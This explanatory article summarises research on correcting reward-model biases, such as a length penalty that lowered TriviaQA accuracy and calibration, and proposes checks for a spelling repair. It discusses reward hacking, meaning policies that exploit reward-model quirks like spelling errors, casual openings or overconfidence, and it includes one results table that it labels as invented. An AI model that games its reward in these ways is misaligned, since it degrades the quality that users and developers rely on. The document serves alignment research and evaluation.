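|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a new bias |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A theorem shows that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish whether correcting a reward model will lead to success, success with a new bias, substitution or overcorrection. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers but different reference models. Any test on those answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality, but optimisation leads to a different outcome in each. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

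A second theorem shows that measuring both policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This is less surprising, because the categories are defined by changes in quality and features between those policies. The developer still needs to measure quality well and know which features to measure.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against a public reward model and penalised length by subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

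| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended TriviaQA questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and there was no statistically significant change in sycophancy. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

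The reason for the decline is less certain. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it even if the reward model doesn't favour confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out or qualify a fact. Either way, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

The researchers also retested two published corrections, one for length alone, with best-of-n selection on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the length correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pooled answers to different prompts. Within individual prompts, four of the reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than any length preference they had before. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so its choices are affected by the correlation within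 prompts, which the pooled figure did not show.

Researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to confirm success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own retests. Another twelve showed policies improving but didn't report how the other unwanted features had changed. The corrections may have worked, but a new bias could have gone unnoticed.

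The paper didn't test spelling, and its only complete training experiment was about length. Its categories are also based on averages, so they could miss a habit that becomes much more common on one kind of prompt and less common on others.

### What a spelling-only repair might change

In the simple case where spelling and tone are independent and each adds its own points to the score, the formula for exponential tilting implies that removing the reward for errors should not change how often the policy uses a casual tone. That frequency depends on the weight given to tone and on β, not on the weight given to errors.

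That is no longer true if the developer trains to a fixed KL divergence. Suppose that errors occur in 1% of the reference model's answers and add 0.99 points, while casual openings occur in 2% and add 0.5. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy makes errors in 59% of its answers and opens casually in 20%, with a KL divergence of about 2.3.

After the repair, errors have no effect on the score and casual openings stay at 20%. But if the developer lowers β until the divergence is 2.3 again, casual openings rise to 74%. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because this example has only two features and a real policy could also use the extra divergence to improve its answers.

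Even at a fixed β, training a reward model to penalise typos could also make it penalise features that occur alongside them. People make more typos when they write casually, so the reward model might learn to penalise a friendly tone. If the added pairs teach it to penalise unusual strings of letters, the policy might replace names and technical terms with vaguer words. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them for spelling.

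### Checking the repair before release

Before retraining, the developer should choose which features to check, so that the results don't influence the choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a spelling repair, the list should also include casual tone, rare words, names, dialect and other signs of human typing.

1. Retrain the reward model and repeat the paired spelling test on new prompts. Run similar paired tests for the other features.
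2. Compare the typical score gap between two ordinary answers before and after the repair. If it has doubled, double β as well.
3. Use best-of-64 with the old and new reward models on the same answers. This is a quick way to find features that the new model selects more often.
4. Train one policy against each reward model, both starting from the original reference model. Repeat the comparison with a reference model from another family, since the outcome of a correction can depend on the starting model.
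5. Measure every feature in the policies' answers and have raters compare the two policies blind.

As with the spelling test, an unexpected result needs a second test on new prompts. Passing the check rules out large changes only in the features the developer measured, so someone should also read a few dozen answers in a row to look for other habits.

The following results are invented. Both policies have the same KL divergence, and each preference rate comes from 400 blind comparisons.

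| Measure | Reference model | Old reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a spelling error | 1% | 59% | 0.5% |
| Words per answer | 110 | 116 | 114 |
| Wrong answers stated without any doubt | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| Answers with a casual opening | 2% | 20% | 46% |
| Raters prefer it to the reference model | – | 61% | 62% |

The repair has removed the spelling errors, but casual openings are more than twice as common as with the old reward model. The ratings differ by less than their margin of error, so they don't show whether the new policy is better.

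To find out whether people want the casual openings, the developer can delete them from some of the new policy's answers and have raters compare the two versions. Each rater should see several answers from the same policy, so that the repetition can affect their judgement. If raters prefer the versions without casual openings, the developer needs to add another set of pairs to the comparisons, this time for those openings, and retrain both models.
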